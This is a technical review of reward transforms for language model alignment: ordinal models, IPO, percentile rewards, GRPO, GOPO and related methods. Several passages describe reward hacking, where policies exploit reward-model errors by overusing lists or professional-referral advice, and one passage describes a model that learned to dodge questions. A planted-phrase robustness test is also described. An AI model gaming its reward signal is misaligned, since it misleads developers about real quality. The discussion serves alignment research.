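Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every pair in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. To stop them from growing without limit, they add a penalty on the squared boundaries. This penalty, rather than the data, sets the overall scale of the rewards. Because it is largest for the outer boundaries, it can also affect the spacing between boundaries.

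The team trained three language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The symmetric version had the highest average in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The older losses had no clear order, since weights beat margins in five of six cases on RewardBench but lost to them in four of six on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

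A more direct test is whether the model can predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model was off by 1.06 levels on average and within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained models with margins, weights and target probabilities, and fitted boundaries to their rewards afterwards. These were off by 1.7 to 2.7 levels, but they are easy to beat. Answering "tie" for every pair would have been off by only about 1.4 levels, based on the distribution of grades in the full dataset. The ordinal model's error is about a quarter lower than that.

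Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the number and size of the models' errors on RewardBench. The ordinal model scored the worse response higher in 282 cases, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the drop in their size is hard to interpret because the penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. Dividing every reward by a constant would also shrink the errors, without improving the model.

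### The same word from different people

One annotator may say "much better" where another with the same preference says "slightly better", and margins and weights based on these grades don't correct for the difference. Survey researchers have long had this problem with rating scales. Asking only which response is better avoids it. Averaging the grades of several annotators, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the effect of individual habits but costs three to five times as much. Guidelines that define each grade also help, and so would the percentages that Liu and colleagues propose, if annotators can estimate them.

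Learned boundaries allow for uneven steps between grades but not for differences between people, because all annotators share them. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their model's tolerance for grading errors by randomly moving every training grade one level up or down. Its average RewardBench score hardly changed, from 0.843 to 0.846, which they take as a sign of robustness. The result also implies that RewardBench scores barely differ between a model trained on accurate grades and one trained on grades that are all a level off, so a high score is little evidence that a model has learned the strength of preferences.

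Random shifts are also less of a problem than consistent habits. If the annotators who handle medical questions use "much better" sparingly and those who handle poems use it freely, the reward model will learn gaps that are too small for medicine and too large for poetry. Fitting separate boundaries for each annotator could correct this if the dataset records who gave each grade and some annotators judge both kinds of prompt.

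The top grade is a problem for all of these methods because it has no upper limit. With ordinal regression, margins and weights, the loss on a "much better" pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows. A target probability limits the gap, but to the same value for every pair with that grade. HelpSteer2's guidelines require annotators to grade a correct answer "much better" than a wrong one, whether the wrong answer misstates a film's release date or gives a dangerous dose of painkiller.

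## From 2023: the transform decides what the policy maximises

A developer may have a number for each response, from a reward model, graded labels or points for each rank. Applying any increasing function to those numbers preserves every ranking, but the choice of function can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose policy P gives the best of four ranked answers half the time and the worst half the time, while policy Q always gives the second best. The table shows their average scores under three of the rank-to-score transforms from 1938 to 1963.

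| Scores | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0 | 0.50 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.30 |
| Exponential | 1.17 | 1.08 |

Equal steps and normal scores favour Q, but exponential scores favour P. Q beats P whenever the score for second place is above the midpoint between the scores for first and last place. Since 2023, researchers have compared such scoring functions for language models in theory and in training runs.

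### Maximising a function of the vote

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state the training problem in terms of votes instead of rewards. Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the policy that supplies the opponents $y'$. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

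$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. The second term is the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]\Big).$$

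Standard reward learning corresponds to the log-odds function, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry curve, the log-odds that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ equal $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over the opponents $y'$ gives the ordinary reward $r(y)$ minus a constant.

The identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, leaves the vote shares unchanged. The policy then maximises its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against $\mu$. If $\mu$ gives every response equally often, the reward for each response is its Borda score, which is equivalent to scoring each person's ranking with equal steps between adjacent ranks.

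A third option is the logarithm of the vote share. The table compares two responses by the share of votes each wins against a fixed reference response, with $\beta=1$. Each entry is the factor by which training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better response rather than the worse one.

| Vote shares of the two responses | Log-odds | Identity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
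| 10% and 19% | 2.11 | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| 50% and 59% | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 90% and 99% | 11.0 | 1.09 | 1.10 |

The identity transform gives a gain of nine percentage points the same weight regardless of the starting point. Log-odds give the most weight to gains near 100%, while log-probability gives the most weight to gains by responses that usually lose. Changing $\beta$ would not remove this difference, because it raises every factor to the same power.

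### Unanimous votes

If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the log-odds are infinite. The formula then gives $y'$ a probability of zero whatever $\beta$ is, so the penalty has no effect. It has little effect when the votes are nearly unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that the reference model gives equally often. The best policy under log-odds always gives the preferred response. With the identity instead, the policy gives it 51% of the time at $\beta=10$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, so the developer can still use $\beta$ to control how strongly the policy favours that response.

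Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will unanimously choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. A separate reward model softens the effect because the limits on its training keep its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a ranking of three responses, with one comparison of each pair. DPO ended up always giving the top response at every penalty strength they tried. Their own method, IPO, which uses the identity function, stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. IPO's loss targets the same gap of $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability, relative to the reference model, between the winner and loser of every pair. The three pairs can't all meet this target, because the gap between first and third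 is the sum of the other two gaps. The loss is lowest with two equal steps of $1/(3\beta)$.

One of their examples doesn't hold up. It has four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO picked the first response and IPO the fourth, and they attribute this to the 99% vote. But the average log-odds are 0.60 for the first response and 0.82 for the fourth. The fourth also has the higher Borda score, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs would rank it higher too. If the 99% vote were 99.9%, the average log-odds would favour the first response, but the Bradley-Terry fit would still favour the fourth. The two can disagree because maximising average log-odds is equivalent to standard reward learning only when the votes follow the Bradley-Terry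 model.

### Diminishing returns above a reference answer

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bradley-Terry reward model and transforms its output. The goal is for the trained model to produce what the original model would produce if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by the chance that the response is good. Training with a reward $u$ and $\beta=1$ multiplies that probability by $e^{u}$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of the chance that the response is good.

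They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance of this, and the transformed reward is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This is the log-probability function from the table above. $u$ rises almost one for one with $r$ far below the reference and is nearly flat far above it. Raising the reward from 4 points below the reference to 2 below adds 1.89 to $u$, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. Under the raw reward, a response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time gets a tenfold advantage over one that beats it 99% of the time. The transform reduces that advantage to a factor of 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses.

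The transform can also reverse the choice between P and Q. Exponential scores favour P, but if the second-best answer is the reference, the transformed averages favour Q, at −0.69 compared with −0.75 for P.

The team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th-percentile reward, estimated from 64 responses per prompt sampled from the starting model. The team evaluated the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training and with another PaLM 2 model. In both evaluations, training on the transformed reward gave better results than training on the raw one at every distance from the starting model.

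The transform also greatly reduced two habits that reward models tend to score too highly. Without it, policies trained for helpfulness learned to format answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness learned to tell users to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference reward made no difference, as the theory predicts, because shifting all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount does not change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero on every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Bradley-Terry data determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt, so a score of zero might be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

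Wang and colleagues also use the transform to combine goals. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. If judgments on the two goals are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on both. This chance is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so training with $\beta=1$ favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

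### Borrowing a utility function from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar shape from a different starting point. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's utility than the one before. Someone with such a utility function is averse to risk and will accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome. The team applies a standard function of this kind above a threshold $t$ and a straight line below it:

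$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-t+1)^{1-c}-1}{1-c} & \text{if } r>t,\\[2mm] b\,(r-t) & \text{if } r\le t.\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ sets how fast returns diminish and $b$ how heavily low rewards count. When $c=1$, the upper part becomes $\log(r-t+1)$. The team searched a small set of values and chose $t=0$, $c=1$ and $b=2$. With these settings, a rise in reward from −2 to −1 adds 2 to utility, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and a rise from 3 to 4 adds 0.22.

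The Inada conditions, a set of economic assumptions, inspired the function. One of them is that the first crumb of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person. The finished function is less extreme because its slope below the threshold is constant, so it penalises a disastrous response by only twice what the raw reward implies.

The team trained Google's Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data, adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward and transforming only the harmlessness reward. A larger Gemma model compared its outputs with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. With ties excluded, the model trained with the transform won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

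Removing the extra penalty on low rewards made the model much less helpful, because it often avoided answering the question. Removing the diminishing returns made little difference, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the penalty matters more. But doubling the harmlessness reward below the threshold also gives harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness, and they did not compare their method with a plain sum that weights harmlessness more heavily. Wang and colleagues tried nine weights for their untransformed baseline and reported the best, so their result is stronger evidence that the shape of the function matters.

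### Rewards as percentiles

Other methods discard the gaps between the reward model's scores and keep only their order. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated reward, $u$, which is the chance that the response beats a random response from the reference model to the same prompt. Applying an increasing function to the original rewards leaves $u$ unchanged. If the reference model can produce very many different responses, their calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so calibration scores each prompt's responses in equal steps. The developer then applies a further function to $u$.

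*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same percentiles and lists several functions to transform them, including the inverse normal CDF, which turns percentiles into normal scores. Normal scores differ more from equal steps here than with four answers, because the policy can choose among thousands of responses. The table applies the formula for the best policy to four functions, with $\beta$ set so that each policy has a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference model.

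| Function of the percentile | Average percentile | Responses from the top 1% | Responses from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential scores, $-\log(1-u)$ | 78th | 28% | 18% |
| Normal scores | 87th | 24% | 5% |
| Equal steps, $u$ | 90th | 10% | 0.7% |
| Log-percentile, $\log u$ | 90th | 9% | 0.2% |

Exponential and normal scores produce many more outstanding responses and also more poor ones. All four policies are based on the same ranking of responses and are equally far from the reference model, so the differences come entirely from the transform.

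Matrenok and colleagues explain why equal steps and the log-percentile give nearly the same policy. With a weak penalty, the best policy draws almost all its responses from near the top, so only the slope of the function there matters. They prove that all strictly increasing functions with a finite value at the top lead to the same best policy once $\beta$ is small enough, though $\beta$ may have to be rescaled to compensate for different slopes. The result does not cover normal and exponential scores, because they grow without limit towards the top.

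#### Matching the function to the way people use the model

Balashankar and colleagues choose the function according to how the developer will deploy the model. Some systems sample several responses and show the user only the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$N$. With four samples and a perfect selector, policy P would give the best answer 94% of the time. An attacker may instead keep asking until the model produces something harmful, and would get the worst answer from P within four attempts 94% of the time. Q would give the second-best answer in both cases.

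For single responses, equal steps give the highest win rate at a given distance from the reference model. $e^{10u}$ is close to ideal for the best of four samples, and $-e^{-10u}$ for the worst of four. These functions imply very different attitudes to risk. In the painkiller example, under $e^{10u}$, a policy that mixes A and D beats one that always gives B if it gives A more than 8% of the time. That threshold rises to 67% under equal steps and 99% under $-e^{-10u}$.

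The team estimated the percentiles from 100 sampled responses per prompt, enough to place every response within about 14 percentage points of its true percentile with 95% confidence. In training runs with PaLM 2, the matched functions raised best-of-four win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries over the best existing method. For harmlessness, they raised the worst-of-four win rate by up to 5%.

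Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration protects against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits mistakes in the reward model. They added a phrase to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected ones in the test data. The phrase caused fewer errors in calibrated reward models. This improvement must come from some part of the procedure other than the percentiles, because they keep the order of any two responses to the same prompt, apart from ties.

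#### Training on one response at a time

Matrenok and colleagues use percentiles because they make a necessary constant easy to calculate. The formula for the best policy gives probabilities only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant depends on every response the model could produce. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Estimating it usefully would take about $10^{40}$ samples if rewards followed a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ were 0.1. When rewards are percentiles, the constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, so their method, QRPO, can calculate a target for each response without comparing it with another. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers that of the rest.

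They compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that adjusts for length) and REBEL, which trains on the difference between two rewards. Each method got the same search over training settings. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
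| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO also did best on programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. Its solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

REBEL uses the actual gaps between rewards, and QRPO, which uses percentiles, did better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transform, because REBEL also trains on pairs and QRPO on single responses. But QRPO needed very little information about strength. On Magpie-Air it compared each training response with a single response from the reference model, so the percentile could only be 0 or 1. On UltraFeedback it used three reference responses.

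Matrenok and colleagues also found that, on Magpie-Air, the Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO learned to prefer longer answers, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL did not. They suggest that DPO and SimPO lose the length correction that developers had built into the reward model's scores when they reduce those scores to preferences. But QRPO also used yes-or-no comparisons in that run, so losing the gaps between scores cannot be the whole explanation.

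Percentile rewards have two drawbacks. Once a policy is much better than the reference model, nearly all its responses are close to the 100th percentile, and the reward hardly distinguishes them. Matrenok and colleagues recommend updating the reference model as training goes on. Methods that rank fresh responses against one another during training avoid this problem. Percentiles also give every prompt the same range of rewards, which is unsafe according to Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

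### Correcting errors or choosing risks

A transform that flattens high rewards may correct for errors in the reward model, or it may reflect a judgment about how much good answers should count relative to bad ones.

The transform may help by correcting for errors in the reward model. Training favours high-scoring responses, so those the reward model overrates become more common, while those it underrates disappear. Capping high scores limits what the policy can gain from these errors, and low scores have less need of a cap. The drop in lists and in advice to see a professional fits this account. So does the fact that, when Wang and colleagues trained for both goals at once, the raw reward did worst far from the starting model, where a policy has had the most opportunity to exploit errors. If so, a more accurate reward model would need less of a transform.

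The transform also helped when the policy stayed close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, and when the team did no further training and picked the best of up to 191 responses. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the way the transformed rewards combine, which penalises a response for failing on either goal. Favouring balance over excellence on one goal would still be a choice even with a perfect reward model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make this choice explicit by describing their function in terms of risk aversion.

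The painkiller example shows how much this judgment matters. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the log-sigmoid transform raises the 67% threshold for mixing A and D to 79% if B is the reference answer and to 84% if C is. Either change would be a mistake if the original rewards were utilities, but Bradley-Terry rewards only measure how lopsided a vote would be. The developer therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a setting such as "the 85th percentile" doesn't make that decision obvious.

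Flattening high scores also does not establish how bad the worst answer is. Below the reference, both transforms depend on the gaps between the reward model's scores, and unanimous votes do not determine the size of those gaps.

The published tests cannot show which attitude to risk is right, because they mostly measure how often a model wins. When Wang and colleagues combined the two goals, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both, which is close to what their transform rewards. Balashankar and colleagues measured the win rates their functions were designed to raise. A model that gave slightly better answers to most prompts and dangerous answers to a few could score well on any of these tests.

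## From evolution strategies to 2026: training on ranks within a group

Percentile rewards compare each response with what a reference model would write, while group methods compare it with several others the policy has just written to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, a response's advantage is a number that determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. A developer can calculate advantages from the sizes of the rewards or only from their order. Using only the order has a long history in evolution strategies, which search for good designs by trial and error.

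### Why evolution strategies use ranks

A modern evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over candidate designs, such as wing shapes. It draws a batch of candidates, measures the fitness of each, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. In the simplest version, each candidate's pull is proportional to its fitness:

$$\nabla J\approx\frac1\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}f(z_k)\,\nabla\log\pi(z_k),$$

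where $\lambda$ is the number of candidates, $f(z_k)$ is the fitness of candidate $z_k$, and $\pi(z_k)$ is the probability of drawing it. Policy gradient methods update a language model in the same way, with rewards in place of fitness.

One extreme value can dominate this sum. If seven candidates have fitness values from 1 to 7 and the eighth has 1,000, the eighth accounts for 97% of the total weight. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) notes that such values can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable, and reports that weights derived from ranks worked best.

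Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, give each rank a fixed weight. With eight candidates, their formula gives 0.37, 0.16, 0.03 and −0.06 to the top four and −0.125 to each of the rest. The best candidate gets 0.37 whether its fitness is 8 or 1,000. In their experience, the exact weights matter little, and weights that fall in equal steps from rank to rank also work.

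They add that the absolute values of the weights should sum to 1, so that changing the weights doesn't also change the learning rate. Their own formula only roughly meets this condition, with a sum of 1.11 for eight candidates.

Using ranks also changes what the search maximises. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) explains that ranks replace fitness with a utility that depends on a candidate's quantile in the current distribution. If that utility rises in equal steps from one rank to the next, each update raises the chance of beating a random draw from that distribution, rather than raising average fitness. This does little harm in a search for one best design, because any increasing transformation of fitness leaves the same design ranked first. It can do more harm in training a language model, which has to make trade-offs.

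### GRPO and the scale of each prompt

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes standardisation as the usual alternative to ranks in evolution strategies. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became well known through DeepSeek's reasoning models, standardises rewards in the same way. The policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

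The group's average takes the place of a separate network that older methods train to predict how well the policy usually does.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what this maximises. In a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order counts. The policy then maximises its win rate against its own previous version, much like the identity transform of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. In very large groups, it maximises

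$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]}{\sigma_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the standard deviation of its rewards on that prompt. The ratios of the gaps within a prompt survive, but each prompt has its own scale.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem rules this out. In their medical example, avoiding the critical error is worth 500 times as much as either of the small improvements. But if half the responses to each prompt contain that prompt's improvement, GRPO gives those responses an advantage of 1 and the others −1 on all three prompts.

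Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when rewards only mark answers right or wrong. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, reports that with such rewards and groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Dividing does more harm when rewards are fractional. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, a list that matches one person's choice can get the same advantage as a list that matches everyone's.

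*ViRA* (2026), a study of agents that zoom in on images, gives a similar case. If 11 of the 12 responses in a group earn the same reward and the other earns slightly less because of an extra zoom, that response's advantage is −3.32, however small the difference. A wrong answer gets only −1 when half the answers in its group are right. Such cases may be rare, and the per-group scaling helped a 2-billion-parameter model in *Many Right Answers*.

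Standardisation also weakens the KL penalty. As the policy settles on one response, the rewards in a group vary less, so dividing by their standard deviation makes reward differences count for more. Vojnovic and Yun analyse a prompt with two possible answers and very large groups. With a penalty of 0.04, the default in a popular training library at the time, the policy ends up giving the better answer at least 99.8% of the time, however small the difference in reward. Under the ordinary RLHF objective with the same penalty, an answer whose reward was 0.04 higher would rise from 50% to only 73%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes average reward the goal again.

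### Eight rewards under GRPO and GOPO

In *GOPO*, Kyuseong Choi and four colleagues propose to discard the gaps within a prompt as well. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their order is more trustworthy than their gaps. Group ordinal policy optimization (GOPO) gives the best response an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and spaces the rest equally. If $\rho(i)$ is the rank of response $i$, counting from the best,

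$$A_i=2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The table shows the advantages both methods assign to eight rewards, including two that nearly tie and one far below the rest. The last column shows GOPO's advantages divided by 1.31, which gives them the same standard deviation as GRPO's.

| Reward | GRPO | GOPO | GOPO at GRPO's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.76 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| 2.60 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
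| 2.20 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 1.81 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1.79 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| 1.40 | 0.15 | −0.86 | −0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.43 | −1.09 |
| −5.80 | −2.58 | −2.00 | −1.53 |

GRPO directs its entire downward push at the last response, which is sensible if that response recommends a dangerous dose of painkiller and the other seven are acceptable. GOPO directs only 44% of its downward push there and the rest at three of the acceptable responses.

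If the −5.80 is a mistake by the reward model, GOPO does better. If the last reward had been 0.60, GRPO would have given the best response an advantage of 1.60. The outlier cuts this to 0.76, while GOPO's advantages stay the same. GRPO limits the outlier's effect, since no advantage in a group of eight can be further from zero than 2.65, but a large outlier still pushes the other responses' advantages closer together.

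The near-tie counts against GOPO. As Bradley-Terry scores, 1.81 and 1.79 imply that a person would prefer the first response 50.5% of the time, so their order is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. GRPO treats the two responses almost identically, but GOPO pushes one up and the other down. By the reward model's estimate, the order is least reliable when the difference is small, yet *GOPO* presents amplifying small differences as a benefit on the grounds that the order is reliable.

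### GOPO's results and the size of its steps

Choi's team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and an existing reward model scored them. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chatting and following instructions. For summarising and chatting, GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of training steps. It judged helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most of these criteria won the comparison.

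For the 8B model, GOPO's win rate on summaries ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 and averaged 0.57 over eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures. On chat, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 and averaged 0.53. GOPO also reached GRPO's final validation reward in about half as many steps. On instruction following, where a program checks the answers, the 1.7B model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

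These gains don't necessarily come from the ranks. The mean squared advantage is always 1 under GRPO, but under GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}.$$

*GOPO* shows that the squared noise in the gradient grows by the same factor. For groups of eight, that factor is 1.71, and the advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as GRPO's. With groups of two, both methods use only the order, and GOPO is GRPO with the advantages doubled. Wierstra and colleagues had kept the total size of their weights constant to avoid such side effects.

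How much this factor speeds up training depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Even with Adam, larger advantages reduce the relative weight of the KL penalty. In the paper's measurements, KL divergence rises faster under GOPO, so after the same number of steps the GOPO model has moved further from where it started.

None of the team's experiments separates the two explanations. A control could use the last column of the table, multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.31, or compare the models at equal KL divergence.

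In the reward curves, GOPO scored higher than GRPO on the reward model used to train both. Faster optimisation is a simpler explanation for this than ranks filtering out that model's errors. If ranks helped by filtering out errors, the benefit should appear mainly with an independent judge, and GRPO, which uses the reward model's actual scores, might well score higher on that model.

The win rates give less clear evidence. If larger steps only gave GOPO a head start, its lead should shrink as GRPO catches up. The 4B model's lead on summaries did shrink, from an average win rate of 56% in the first 40% of training to just over 51% afterwards. But the 8B model's lead on summaries held steady, and the 4B model's lead on chat grew.

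### Ranking the responses directly

*RankBuffer* (2026) starts from a ranking instead of converting scores into one. For each prompt, it keeps a list of earlier responses in order of quality. A language model judge decides where each new response belongs in the list, then ranks any new responses that land in the same interval. The method converts the resulting order into equally spaced rewards from −1 to 1, then standardises them as GRPO does. The standardised rewards almost exactly match the last column of the table, so the method has no built-in advantage in scale over GRPO.

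The RankBuffer team trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, again with groups of eight. For the GRPO baseline, the same judge scored each response separately.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RankBuffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 31.1 | 72.7 | 82.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.3 | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| WildBench v2 | 37.2 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| WritingBench | 62.5 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

Larger advantages cannot explain this improvement, but better information from the judge could. Separate scores often tied or clustered, whereas the rankings came from direct comparisons, so the two methods differ in what the judge saw as well as in how they spaced the rewards. The same judge also graded all four benchmarks, which may favour the method that best learns that judge's preferences. *RRC* (2026), whose best-performing variant scores responses by their pairwise wins within the group, did about as well as RankBuffer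 but used more than twice as many judge tokens.

### An ablation with jokes

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, compared ranks and magnitudes using the same judgments. For each of 1,200 prompts they had 24 jokes, which a language model judged in pairs to give each joke a rating. They initially kept the sizes of the rating gaps because they thought these carried information about how strong the preferences were. For one headline, the top three jokes were rated 1053.4, 1053.3 and 1053.1, and the fourth was rated 1019.2. Equally spaced ranks would treat the gap between third and fourth as the same size as the gap between first and second.

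A model with 7 billion parameters trained on standardised ratings scored 1,093 on a test with 50 headlines, while another trained on ranks spaced equally from −1 to 1 scored 955. Given that difference, the first model's jokes should win about 69% of comparisons with the second's.

Ajayi and Mitra's training method doesn't fit their conclusion that ranks penalise good jokes and reward poor ones for the sake of symmetry. The method trains the model to imitate all 24 jokes, with weights proportional to $e^{A_i}$. These weights are all positive, so no joke is penalised. Adding a constant to all the advantages leaves the weights unchanged, so centring the median at zero has no effect.

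The size of the advantages does have an effect. In *HumorGen*, their standard deviation was 1 for the ratings but 0.60 for the ranks. With ranks, the best joke therefore counted about seven times as much as the worst. With a standard deviation of 1, it would have counted 28 times as much. The model trained on ranks may have done worse because it imitated poor jokes too closely. In both *GOPO* and *HumorGen*, training worked better with the advantages that had the larger scale, which were the ranks in *GOPO* and the ratings in *HumorGen*.

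Neither version improved on the model they both started from, which was trained only to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt and scored 1,145. A cleaner experiment would score each response once, then train one model on standardised scores and another on standardised ranks with the same standard deviation.

### Ranks in the reward model

Ranks can also be used one stage earlier, to train the reward model. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this with people's ratings of a simulated robot's behaviour, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its method, R4, takes one recording from each rating class, and the reward model predicts a total reward for each recording. A smooth version of sorting turns these totals into approximate ranks, and the loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if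 the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is 2/3.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and exact ranks, a reward function minimizes R4's loss if and only if it puts the classes in the right order. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 fit three classes perfectly, and so do totals of 0, 1 and 100. They present this as a strength because the loss never excludes the person's true reward function, but it also means that the loss doesn't determine the gaps between classes. The robot still learns from the predicted rewards themselves, so R4 ignores gaps when fitting the reward and then uses whatever gaps the network has produced. GOPO does the reverse, using gaps when fitting the reward and ignoring them when training the policy.

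The method R4 replaces sets numerical boundaries between classes and pulls every total towards the middle of its class. R4 did better on three robot tasks with simulated ratings. In a study with eight people, who gave 100 ratings per task and used between four and 12 classes, R4 led to faster learning and higher scores on both tasks. These results support not fixing the spacing between classes in advance when the ratings don't specify it. They are weaker evidence that the learned gaps are right, because the tasks mostly reward doing one thing well, such as hopping forward, and involve few trade-offs.

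### When gaps are noise and when they are information

Discarding the size of reward gaps removes noise when size has little to do with quality. Reward models often produce such gaps, because when annotators agree on which response is better, the distance between the two scores depends on how training was limited. A developer can partly check for this by collecting several judgments of each of a set of new pairs. If people agree no more often on pairs with large predicted gaps than on pairs with small ones, the gap sizes are probably noise. If agreement rises with the gap, using ranks discards useful information about which comparisons to trust, and ranking near-ties adds noise.

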